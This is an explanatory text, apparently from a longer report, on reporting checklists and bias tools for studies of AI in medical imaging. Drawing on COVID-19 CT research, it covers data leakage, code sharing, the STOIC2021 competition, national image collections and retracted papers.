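The journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the first version of the CLAIM checklist in March 2020. *Staking our CLAIM*, by the journal's editor, Kahn, credits the checklist to a group with expertise in machine learning, data science and radiology, along with experienced journal editors. It had 42 items and was modelled on the older STARD checklist for diagnostic accuracy. Many COVID-19 researchers wrote their papers before CLAIM appeared or within a few months afterwards, and may not have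 known about it.

The current version of CLAIM has 44 items. Tejani, Klontzas and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, revised the checklist with a panel of doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians, 72 of whom completed two rounds of a survey on what to keep, change or add. Authors now answer each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and should give the page and line for every "yes" and a reason for any other answer. A new item covers scan details such as the scanner's manufacturer and the slice thickness, which would help readers notice when two classes of images came from different scanners.

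Tejani and colleagues also changed some terms. They prefer "reference standard" to "ground truth", because the label may be wrong. They recommend "internal testing" and "external testing" instead of "validation", which is ambiguous. Other guidelines have not followed. The 2025 update of PROBAST uses "validation data" for any data on which researchers evaluate a model, so readers still have to work out what the word means in each paper.

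Two other reporting guidelines overlap with CLAIM. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, whether a neural network or a conventional statistical formula. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts STARD to AI and was developed in consultation with more than 240 people. One item covers the test's intended use and how it would fit into existing work, which few COVID-19 papers made clear.

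For clinical trials of AI, researchers use SPIRIT-AI when they write the protocol and CONSORT-AI when they report the results. Both date from 2020, according to *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*. DECIDE-AI covers the early live evaluation that comes before a trial.

The main recent change among the bias tools is PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) intend as a replacement for the 2019 tool. Both of the large COVID-19 reviews used the 2019 version, which did not address how neural networks handle predictors. This helps explain why the 2021 team often could not rate the predictors. PROBAST+AI also has separate questions about how researchers developed a model and how they evaluated it. This suits a hospital considering a finished model, because the hospital needs to judge the test, and a model developed on poor data can still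 do well in a sound one.

QUADAS-2 covers the choice of patients, the test under study, the reference standard, and flow and timing. A reviewer checking flow and timing would notice a swab taken a week after the CT. QUADAS-C is a version for studies that compare tests, such as readings with and without AI. Zhao and colleagues used it in their review of cancer imaging.

| Instrument | Purpose | Date and length |
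|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Reporting a study of AI in medical imaging | 2020 (42 items), updated 2024 (44 items) |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting the development or evaluation of a prediction model | 2024 |
| STARD-AI | Reporting the accuracy of an AI diagnostic test | September 2025; 18 new or modified items in addition to those of STARD 2015 |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting an early evaluation in live use | 17 AI-specific and 10 general items |
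| SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI | Writing the protocol of a trial, reporting its results | 2020 |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging prediction models and studies of them | March 2025; 16 questions on development, 18 on evaluation |
| QUADAS-2, QUADAS-C | Judging bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy | Four areas |

CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI all apply to a paper that trains a CT classifier and reports its accuracy. CLAIM is the natural choice because it covers image processing and training in detail. STARD-AI suits a study that tests a finished model on new patients better.

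### A vague methods paragraph and a complete one

This made-up paragraph resembles many from 2020:

> We collected 1,200 CT images of COVID-19 and 1,200 normal CT images from a hospital and a public source. We resized and augmented the images, using 80% for training and 20% for validation. We fine-tuned five pretrained networks, and the best one reached 99.2% accuracy.

The table shows what is missing, with item numbers from the 2024 version of CLAIM.

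| Item | Missing information | Fault it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Data sources | Which source supplied each class | The network recognises the source |
| 8. Inclusion criteria | Who the patients were and how the researchers chose them | Severe cases compared with healthy people |
| 10. Selection of subsets | Who picked the slices, and how | Only slices with obvious lesions |
| 13. Acquisition protocol | Scanner and slice thickness | Different settings in the two classes |
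| 14. Reference standard | How the researchers knew who was infected | Diagnoses taken from the scans themselves |
| 20. Level of the split | Whether one patient's slices can be in both sets | Data leakage |
| 21. Sample size | How the researchers decided on the size of the test set | Too few patients |
| 25. Training details | Whether augmentation came before the split | Copies of test images in the training set |
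| 26. Final model | Which data decided the best network | A winner chosen on the test data |
| 29. Uncertainty | A confidence interval | A result due partly to chance |
| 33. External data | Whether the researchers tested the model elsewhere | A model that works at one hospital |
| 36. Patient characteristics | Age and sex in each set | A network that recognises age |

The researchers could describe the same study like this:

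> In this retrospective study, we took 1,200 slices from 60 adults with a positive RT-PCR test at hospital A (March–April 2020, slices 1 mm thick) and 1,200 from 40 adults in public dataset B whose scans radiologists had reported as normal (2017, slices 2.5 mm thick). The median age was 67 in the first group and 41 in the second, and 55% of each group were men. A radiologist chose 20 slices with visible lesions from each infected patient. We left out 14 other infected patients who had no visible lesions. We drew 30 slices at random from each control. We divided the slices at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so nearly every patient has slices in both sets. We then augmented the training slices only. We did not calculate a sample size. We compared five networks on the 480 test slices and report the most accurate, which classified 476 correctly (99.2%, 95% confidence interval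 97.9% to 99.7%, treating slices as independent). We did no external test because no other hospital could share scans.

This version addresses every item in the table, but the study is as flawed as before. A reader can now see that the network could have separated the classes by slice thickness or age. The researchers removed the hardest cases by leaving out 14 patients and choosing slices with lesions. They also trained on nearly all the test patients, used the test data to pick the best network and calculated the confidence interval as if the 480 slices came from 480 people.

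Careful reviewers could still disagree about whether the paper meets item 20. The checklist itself lists only the level at which the sets are separate, which the researchers report. But Tejani and colleagues add in their explanation that images of the same patient generally should not appear in more than one set.

Under PROBAST+AI, a good description is less able to compensate for a bad design. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, which applies the tool, treats a "no" or "probably no" to a question about a model's evaluation as indicating a high risk of bias in that area. The leak alone would therefore be enough to rate the analysis at high risk of bias.

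A paper that doesn't explain how the researchers split the data might get a milder rating than one that openly reports a flawed split. The reviewer has to answer "no information", which may leave the risk of bias unclear instead of high. Journals can remove this advantage by refusing to assess a paper until the authors supply the missing details.

The researchers could fix some of the faults by dividing the patients into training, validation and test sets and rerunning the analysis. The other faults require new controls, so rewriting the paper would not fix them.

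In CLAIM, Tejani and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a public dataset keep its established split, so that others can compare results. This is sensible if the split is sound, but it could also spread a faulty split, such as the leaky one that came with one version of the eye-scan dataset described earlier. Researchers should check an established split before they adopt it.

### Which items researchers still leave out

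*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak et al., 2025) combined the ratings from earlier reviews that had applied the 2020 checklist. Item-by-item ratings were available for 421 studies published between 1997 and 2024. The median study reported 26 of the 42 items, or 68% of those that applied to it. One study in ten reported fewer than half of the applicable items.

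More than half of the sample, 222 of the 421 studies, came from a single review of brain tumour imaging, so that review team's judgements have a large effect on the totals. Another 37 are the deep-learning papers that passed the 2021 COVID-19 team's screen. The sample leaves out the far larger number that failed, so the figures probably make COVID-19 papers look better than they were.

Eleven items were missing from at least half of the studies to which they applied. Some, such as how the researchers removed patients' names, would have little effect on a reader's trust in the reported accuracy. Others matter a great deal, including sample size, confidence intervals, the handling of missing data, the number of patients excluded, the characteristics of patients in each data set and an analysis of the model's mistakes.

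Two smaller reviews give exact counts. *Comparative Performance of Deep Learning and Radiologists* (Roest, Fransen and colleagues, 2022) rated eight studies of prostate MRI. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (Fanelli, Tisci and colleagues, 2026) rated ten studies of X-rays of dental implants. The table shows how many studies in each review reported each item adequately.

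| Item | Koçak and colleagues, 421 studies | Roest and colleagues, 8 studies | Fanelli and colleagues, 10 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size and its justification | Under half | 0 | 1 |
| Patient characteristics in each set | Under half | – | 0 |
| Access to the study protocol | Under half | – | 0 |
| Methods for explaining the output | Under half | – | 1 |
| Testing on external data | At least half | 2 | 0 |

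The reviews differ most on external testing, perhaps partly because reviewers score papers that admit to having no external test differently. Under the 2024 wording, authors without one should note and justify the limitation, so a lenient reviewer could accept the admission as adequate reporting. The first column therefore doesn't show that half of the studies tested their models at another hospital.

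Reviewers marked the item on the level of the split "not applicable" in at least half of the 421 studies, although it applies to almost any study with separate training and test sets. The brain tumour review was large enough to produce this result almost on its own. Koçak and colleagues excluded items marked "not applicable" when they calculated compliance, so a paper that gave no information about possible leakage may not have lost marks for the omission.

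Average adherence varies widely between fields. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* (Bhandari, Scott and colleagues, 2023) examined 138 studies of glioma, a type of brain tumour, and found that they reported an average of 20 of 42 items (range 10 to 31). Roest and colleagues found a median of 74% of applicable items, and Fanelli and colleagues a mean of 73%. An average reveals little, though, since none of the ten studies behind the 73% figure had an external test.

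Koçak and colleagues also looked for trends in reporting over time among papers published after CLAIM appeared. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no trend and 1 when reporting always improves from one year to the next.

| Item | Correlation with publication year after CLAIM |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 0.25 |
| Diagram of patients included and excluded | 0.20 |
| Patient characteristics in each set | 0.13 (not significant) |
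| External testing | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Confidence intervals and significance tests | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Image preparation | −0.22 |
| Clinical role of the model | −0.30 |

Researchers now justify their sample sizes more often, though most still don't. External testing and the reporting of confidence intervals have not clearly improved, and later papers were less likely to explain what a doctor would use the model for. A few of the weaker trends could be due to chance, because 42 items were tested without correction for multiple tests.

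### Whether guidelines have improved papers

The evidence that CLAIM itself improved reporting is weak. In the 421 studies, compliance, meaning the share of applicable items that were reported, was higher after CLAIM's publication than before (P = 0.004), but the number of items reported did not differ significantly (P = 0.153). Some of the increase may therefore have come from reviewers marking more items as inapplicable.

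The timing also gives little reason to think that the checklist directly improved reporting. If researchers were gradually adopting it, compliance should have kept rising after 2020, but Koçak and colleagues found no such trend. Over the whole period, the correlation between year and compliance was 0.12, so the year accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the studies' compliance ranks. Other changes, such as stricter peer reviewers or more statisticians on research teams, could explain an improvement that small.

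The effect of a checklist may take longer to appear. Koçak and colleagues point to follow-up studies of STARD, which found slow but significant improvements in reporting. Those studies also followed papers over time, so some of the improvement may be due to a general rise in standards rather than the checklist.

Papers in higher-ranked journals reported more of the items. Editors and reviewers at those journals may enforce better reporting, but the journals can also choose from more manuscripts and may attract more experienced authors. *Radiology* had the highest median among the ten journals and platforms with the most papers in the sample, but that median comes from only nine papers.

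Few journals make checklists compulsory, which also makes it hard to learn whether requiring them works. Koçak and colleagues cite surveys showing that imaging journals rarely require an AI-specific guideline, although CLAIM is the one these journals recommend most often. A journal could test a requirement by randomly choosing which authors must submit a completed checklist, then having readers who don't know which authors were chosen rate the published papers. The readers should rate risk of bias as well as reporting, because a requirement might lead authors to describe their studies better without making the studies any less flawed.

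That outcome is likely when authors first see the checklist at submission, because they have already chosen the patients and collected the scans. They can add a missing age table but not a better control group. The same checklist could do more at the planning stage. A researcher who has to state in advance how the data will be split may realise that the split should be by patient, and one who has to describe an external test still has time to find another hospital.

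### Criticisms and replies

Authors can tick a checklist item without supplying the information. *CLAIM*, a completed form for the 2020 version hosted by the journal *Acta Orthopaedica*, has a cross beside items such as the study's design and goal, so an editor would have to search the paper for each one. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a completed form for STARD-AI, gives the paragraph where each of the first items appears. To make items easier to find, the 2024 version of CLAIM encourages page and line numbers. These also make a false "yes" easier to catch, but only if someone checks them. Koçak and colleagues recommend that journals audit the forms.

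**Disagreement between reviewers.** In 28 of the 33 reviews that Koçak and colleagues examined for overall adherence, more than one reviewer rated the papers, but only three of those 28 reported how consistent the ratings were. Two of the three found good agreement on total scores, with intraclass correlations above 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement. But reviewers can give a paper the same total and still disagree about which items it reports. For example, if two reviewers each find 30 of 42 items, and the 12 that one marks missing are all different from the 12 that the other marks missing, they disagree about 24 items.

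The option to mark an item as inapplicable adds to the problem. The lowest-rated study in the dental review reported 27 of 40 applicable items, or 67.5%. If another reader decided that four of the missing items did not apply, the same paper would score 27 out of 36, or 75%, which is above that review's average. Tejani and colleagues added this option to the form because panel members pointed out that some items do not suit every study. They ask for a written reason, which should discourage careless use, but readers can still disagree about whether an item applies.

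Some reviewers found checklist items too strict or too technical. Roest and colleagues recommended CLAIM to authors, but found that its results did not always match their impression of a study's quality, because researchers rarely satisfy some very specific criteria in full. This is a fair complaint about CLAIM as a measure of quality, but less of a problem for a reporting guideline, since an author can leave an item unmet and explain why.

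Many checklists for AI studies overlap. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* lists eight tools from 2020 alone. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (2026) found 16 relevant publications, eight general and eight for particular specialties or uses. *MAIC–10 brief quality checklist for publications using artificial intelligence and medical images* (Cerdá-Alberich, Solana and colleagues, 2023) compared six lists and reduced them to ten items. A shorter list is easier to complete, but it also gave authors one more to choose from. Overlap does the least harm when a journal names one guideline for each type of study.

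### Why a total score can hide a serious flaw

Reviewers often treat a study's total score on a checklist as a measure of its quality. Belue and Turkbey (2022), in *Tasks for artificial intelligence in prostate MRI*, called the percentage score an objective assessment, and *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network*, a 2026 review, urged the developers of CLAIM to add an official scoring system. Tejani and colleagues, however, state that they did not design CLAIM for scoring.

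*AI-driven assessment of over-scanning in chest CT* (Bani-Ahmad, England and colleagues, 2025) shows why their caution is justified. The review rated five studies of software that measures how far a scan extends beyond the lungs, because over-scanning exposes patients to unnecessary radiation. A study by Kim and colleagues met 29 of the 44 items, close to the average of 29.6. It even met three of the five items on the reference standard, the same number as two of the other studies.

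Yet the reference standard was the study's main weakness. The researchers defined the correct scan range as from the thyroid cartilage in the neck to the lower end of the kidney, well beyond the lungs. Using QUADAS-2, Bani-Ahmad and colleagues rated this as a high risk of bias. The CLAIM score could not detect the problem, because authors can report an unsuitable reference standard in full.

Some critics object that all items count equally, and Koçak and colleagues suggest giving them weights. This would help less than it might seem. Suppose that 43 items are worth one point each and the level of the split is worth w points. A paper that omits only the level of the split scores

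43 / (43 + w).

The score would fall below a pass mark of 70% only if a single item counted more than 18 times as much as each of the others, but several other items are just as important for a CT study.

Total checklist scores are more useful for comparing large groups of papers, for instance to see whether a field reports more than it did five years ago. The scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) is meant for this. Even then, it is more informative to count the studies that meet each item, as *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* does for CLAIM.

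A reviewer of a single paper can decide in advance which few items are essential for judging the study, as the 2021 team did with eight. For CT diagnosis, these should include where the images in each class came from, how patients were recruited, the reference standard, whether the data were split by patient or by image, how the final model was chosen, and the results per patient. If any item is missing, the reviewer should ask the authors for it before considering the accuracy. Once all the items are reported, the reviewer can use PROBAST+AI or QUADAS-2 to judge the study itself.

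## Code, data sharing and peer review

Readers can judge a study's design from a complete description, but another team needs the code and the data to check whether the program did what the researchers describe. Most COVID-19 imaging papers came without code, and peer reviewers accepted many that had serious faults.

### Three ways to repeat a study

| What the second team does | What it needs | What a matching result shows |
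|---|---|---|
| Re-runs the original code on the original data | Code, data, the list of patients in each set, random seeds | The published figure really came from this program |
| Writes its own program from the paper | A full description and the same data | The figure does not depend on a bug or an undisclosed setting |
| Repeats the study on new patients | The trained model, or enough detail to train it again, and a clear definition of who counts as diseased | The finding holds outside the original dataset |

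Re-running a study's code reproduces any data leak in the study. Anyone who re-ran COVID-Net on the slice-level split of the Isfahan scans would expect an accuracy of about 99% again, as would a team that rebuilt the network from the paper and split the slices in the same way. A test on new patients would show an accuracy closer to 60%.

A result that doesn't match the original is harder to interpret than one that does. When a rebuilt network does worse than the published one, the original figure may be wrong, or the paper may have left out a setting needed to rebuild the network correctly. When a model does worse on new patients, those patients may be harder to diagnose than the original ones.

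Shared code is still valuable because it lets another team change one part of a study and keep the rest. Pham had published his code, so Altaf and colleagues could re-examine his 96.2% by changing only the data split.

Altaf and colleagues thanked Pham for the code and wrote that they did not mean to invalidate his study. Studies whose code was kept private were much harder to test in this way, so the papers that others have corrected are not necessarily the worst ones.

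### What researchers need to share

Shared code should include the programs that split the patients, prepare the images and calculate the results, as well as the network itself. Sharing the trained weights lets a hospital test the model without retraining it. A list of anonymous patient IDs for each set lets others check whether any patient appears in more than one.

Public datasets and code change over time. Roberts and colleagues recommend saving a copy of the dataset or quoting its date or version, and giving the exact version identifier for the code. Otherwise, a second team may download a dataset with the same name but different images.

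A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, which may determine the data split, the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. The accuracy of Pham's best network had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across his five random splits, so a single run with another seed could easily give 91%.

Even with the same seed, two runs may differ slightly, because graphics processors round each sum and do not always add numbers in the same order. In the single-precision arithmetic that many networks use, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the processor does the addition first, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Roberts and colleagues accept that perfect replication may be impossible, but still ask for the seeds and the actual division of the data.

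Preprocessing also has to match that used in training exactly. *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge* (Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which one team cut off the Hounsfield values at −1,350 and 150, and another at −1,024 and 512. If a hospital ran one team's weights with the other team's preprocessing, the network would receive brightness values unlike those in its training data.

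### A competition that ran the entrants' training code

In many competitions, the organisers release the test images and entrants send back their predictions, which they could alter by hand. Some organisers prevent this by asking for a finished program and running it themselves. In the final of STOIC2021, entrants had to submit their training code, which the organisers ran on private scans.

The scans came from the study of 10,735 French emergency patients described earlier. Entrants had to predict which patients with COVID-19 would be intubated or die within a month. The organisers also measured how well each model detected the infection, but this did not affect the ranking.

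1. In December 2021 the organisers released 2,000 scans with swab results, outcomes, age and sex.
2. Teams tested their models on 200 hidden patients, with a wait of seven days between attempts. This allowed each team about 16 attempts before the deadline in April 2022. In total, 30 teams submitted 119 models.
3. Each team then had a single attempt on a different hidden set. This limited the advantage of tuning a model to the first 200 patients.
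4. The organisers invited the best teams to the final, and eight submitted training code. The organisers trained the models on 9,724 patients and tested them on others.

Only three of the eight programs finished at the first attempt. The organisers checked the error messages for private information before returning them, and let the teams practise on the public scans. Three teams then submitted corrected code that worked, bringing the total to six. The teams had instructions, a working example and the prospect of up to $10,000 in cloud-computing credit, so code that nobody outside the original group has run may well fail more often.

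The winning model had an AUC of 0.815 for severe disease, compared with 0.775 for the organisers' simple baseline. A formula from the original French study had reached 0.69 using clinical data and radiologists' findings. On a comparable group of 367 test patients, a combination of the three best models reached 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.85).

For detecting COVID-19, the best single model had an AUC of 0.845 and the baseline 0.818. The winner of the severity ranking reached only 0.616 at this task, which Boulogne and colleagues attribute to detection not being rewarded. A team that concentrated on diagnosis might therefore do better than 0.845. Even so, these models were trained on thousands of patients and tested on a hidden set, and their AUCs were far below the 0.99 of some small studies from 2020.

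Errors in the swab results probably lowered the detection scores. When doctors in the French study repeated the swab in patients who had typical symptoms but a negative first result, 39% were positive. The scores are also weak evidence of performance at other hospitals, because the organisers drew the training and test patients at random from the same collection.

All six models outperformed their teams' earlier entries after training on the larger dataset. Some teams had also changed their methods, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. But one team's model improved without a change in methods, which suggests that the data helped.

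The organisers published the code for all six models, so other groups can retrain them on their own scans. These groups also know that someone other than the developers has already made the code work.

### National image collections

Two national projects set out to replace the improvised datasets of early 2020. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) describes the British one, NCCID. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes part of the American one, the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center. Three professional bodies, including the American College of Radiology (ACR), run MIDRC.

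| | NCCID | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7,685 patients and 24,465 imaging studies in the training set in 2021 | 37,000 patients and over 84,000 studies in the ACR's part by January 2024 |
| Open to researchers | Training set, on request | About 80% of the data, publicly |
| Held back | Validation set, for testing products before the health service buys them | About 20%, for independent testing |

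The MIDRC figures come from ACR (2024). NCCID later grew to more than 20,000 patients, according to *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*.

NCCID and MIDRC both contain far more X-rays than CT scans. In October 2020, 2,677 of the 19,945 studies in NCCID's training set (13%) were CT studies. In a sample of 5,000 MIDRC patients, 18% had a CT.

NCCID avoids several of the faults found in COVID-CT. Its images are in the original DICOM format. Its patients without COVID-19 are people who had a swab test and chest imaging at the same hospitals, not healthy volunteers or textbook cases. Both projects keep all of a patient's images in the same set, even when new scans arrive months later.

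MIDRC also balances the open and held-back data by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, age, sex, race and ethnicity. The program groups patients who have the same combination of characteristics, then assigns about 80% of each group to the open data. Baughan and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 patients, with 9,072 possible combinations even when hospital was left out. The method balanced most categories better than simple random assignment, but did not help with very rare ones.

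Neither design removes errors in the swab results. Cushnan and colleagues warn that some NCCID patients labelled negative were probably infected. Busy hospitals also left gaps in the records. In October 2020, 1,307 of 7,500 patients had clinical data but no images yet, and smoking status was available for only a quarter of the infected patients. Some staff wrote dates in the British order and others in the American order, so 03/04 could mean 3 April or 4 March.

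*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* drew on NCCID's collection of 45,635 X-rays from 26 hospital centres to compare models. The researchers removed every case from the Leeds area before training so that they could test the models separately on data from a Leeds hospital. A similar study of CT would have fewer scans.

### The limits set by privacy and cost

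NCCID's software removes names and other identifying details before saving an image to disk, and researchers must apply for access. An academic partner needs approval from the study's steering committee and a signed agreement to use the private part of the French data.

Such precautions protect patients but make some checks harder. For example, the public version of the Chinese dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used does not identify the hospitals. MIDRC's compromise is to give each hospital an anonymous code that researchers can use to divide the data.

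Hiding a competition's test images stops entrants from tuning their models to them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the images for duplicates or faulty labels. Outsiders have to trust the organisers, who should therefore publish how they selected and labelled the patients.

Labelling takes a lot of work. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to score the severity of COVID-19 on X-rays. Twenty-two radiologists labelled the images, with one reading for each of 2,079 training images and three for each of 1,267 candidates for the validation and test sets, or about 5,900 readings in total. The organisers then dropped 256 of the candidates so that the rest would match the age, sex and ethnic mix of American COVID-19 patients.

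Nine algorithms reached the final test on 814 X-rays. The best agreed with the reference scores at a kappa of 0.885, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Sets of readings by different radiologists agreed less well with each other, at 0.68 to 0.74. The reference combined three readings, which gave it less random error than any one of them, so the algorithm's higher score doesn't show that it was better than a radiologist. Winners had to publish their algorithms to receive a cash prize.

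Computing is another expense. STOIC2021 allowed each finalist up to 120 hours on two powerful graphics processors, which Amazon's cloud-computing division paid for. One team had planned to combine three networks but could train only one within these limits.

Data collections cost much more than competitions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded MIDRC $9.84 million for the year from August 2021, according to NIH's *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) for Rapid Response*. A collection also needs support long after an emergency has ended. In May 2026, NIH asked organisations that could support MIDRC's next stage to come forward (*NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center*, 2026).

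### How flawed papers passed review

Many faults reached peer-reviewed journals, so the lack of review for preprints does not account for all of them. All 16 studies in the meta-analysis by Poly and colleagues were peer-reviewed, yet all had a high risk of bias in their reference standard. Pham's paper appeared in *Scientific Reports*, an established journal.

There is good evidence that researchers relied heavily on data whose origin reviewers could not easily check. Of the 61 papers examined in the preprint by Roberts and colleagues, 32 used public datasets, many of which accepted images from anyone. Private data were no easier to check, because reviewers had only the researchers' description of the patients.

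There is also good evidence of duplicated effort. Jemioło and colleagues found that at least one review had covered half of the 165 studies they traced by the end of July 2020, but that many studies had been available three months earlier. More than half of the reviews ignored all previous ones. This shows that review authors were writing without checking what others had done, but not that journals had lowered their standards.

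Speed is a likely cause. Jemioło and colleagues cite reports that urgency led journals to make exceptions to their usual standards. They count about 237,000 COVID-19-related papers by early 2022, which must have made it hard to find enough qualified reviewers. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because most deep-learning studies of medical imaging already had a high risk of bias before the pandemic.

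Reviewers may also have lacked some of the knowledge they needed. A radiologist should notice that controls aged one to five are a poor match for adult patients, but may not ask whether slices from one patient are in both the training and test sets. A programmer may ask about the slices but miss the age mismatch. The radiologist who defended the pictures in COVID-CT, for instance, gave a medical answer to a technical question. Altaf and colleagues also blame urgency and limited expertise in machine learning, but they did not examine who had reviewed the papers.

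Rewarding high scores may have made overstated accuracy more common. When Silva and colleagues kept each patient's slices together in splitting the Brazilian data, the network they tested scored about 12 points lower. A group that used only this sounder split would therefore have looked worse than its competitors in a table of published results. Most papers at the MICCAI conference claimed that their methods outperformed earlier ones, which suggests that authors believe they need such a claim, but this does not show that editors rejected honest papers with lower scores.

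### Retractions and the continued use of weak datasets

Publishers have retracted at least five papers on detecting COVID-19 with AI, including three that used CT, because their peer review was not genuine.

Emerald retracted two of the CT papers in 2024, citing evidence of compromised peer review from an investigation into a series of submissions. One was *Image recognition of COVID-19 using DarkCovidNet architecture based on convolutional neural network* (Emerald, *Retraction notice*, 2024). The other was on diagnosis from 3D CT scans, and its authors disagree, according to the notice (Emerald, *Retraction notice*, 2024).

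The third CT paper was Farhan Abbas's *Efficient intelligent compression and recognition system-based vision computing* (2022). The publisher, SPIE, found "systematic manipulation of the publication process" in a guest-edited section. Abbas did not agree with the retraction.

The other two notices do not specify the type of scan. The Frontiers Editorial Office (2024), in *Retraction*, reported that someone had used false identities to review a paper on a network called PSCNN. The office later added that the notice did not imply the co-authors were involved. The journal *Soft Computing* retracted *Cognitive computing-based COVID-19 detection* (2024) after its publisher found problems such as compromised review and irrelevant references in a group of articles. Two of the authors disagreed.

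According to the five retraction notices, the publishers lost confidence in the findings because of how the papers had been reviewed. None of the notices mentions data leakage, unsuitable controls or a shortcut, so the reported accuracy may or may not have been right. An honestly reviewed paper that split its data by slice would not have been retracted on any of these grounds.

Retraction may also be too severe for researchers who described a poor design truthfully. A journal could instead attach a warning that links to the re-test. Without the warning, someone who finds Pham's paper may never learn of the lower figure.

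Vangala and colleagues showed that faulty datasets of brain tumour images were still in circulation in 2026, and Ivchenko showed the same for chest CT. Neither study counted how many new papers use COVID-CT or the children's X-rays, so they don't establish how common the problem still is in COVID-19 research.

### What evidence supports the proposed remedies

Requiring researchers to publish their code has the most direct support. Published code made Altaf and colleagues' re-test possible, and STOIC2021 shows that someone has to run the code. A journal could ask for a few sample images and have an editor or reviewer confirm that the program works on them. This would take much less work than training the model again, though it would not detect a leak. Where patient data must stay private, researchers can still publish the code and the anonymous patient lists.

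**Mixed review teams** are a reasonable idea, but little evidence supports them. Roberts and colleagues recommend reviewers from both medicine and machine learning, and paired clinicians with non-clinicians in four of the five teams that screened papers for their own review. They did not test whether mixed pairs found more faults than other pairs. A journal could test this by sending the same manuscripts, with known faults added, to both kinds of team.

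A registered protocol is a public plan that researchers file before they analyse the data. It can set the main measure, the operating threshold and the rule for excluding patients. The evidence that registration helps in CT studies is indirect. For example, setting the threshold in advance would have prevented the inflated sensitivity in the depression study described earlier. Registration protects less in retrospective studies, because researchers can look at archived scans before they file the plan. It also doesn't prevent poor controls unless someone reviews the plan.

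Journals could refuse claims about diagnostic accuracy that rest only on datasets with known faults. A complete ban on papers using such datasets would be a mistake, since Altaf and colleagues needed COVID-CT to show what was wrong with it. The narrower rule would take little effort and would remove the advantage of an easy high score, but its effect is uncertain. Editors would need an up-to-date list of faulty datasets, the same images can reappear under a new name in composite datasets, and authors could submit to a less strict journal.

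Funding supports validation work, which brings researchers little credit. STOIC2021 and the MIDRC competition show that organisers can run independent tests when someone pays for them. In July 2026 the NIH announced a programme for AI tools that combine medical images with other health data, including a centre to test the tools independently, according to ACR (2026). Applications were due in October, so it is too early to judge the results. The centre is meant to test tools from that programme, so hospitals will need other ways to check the rest.
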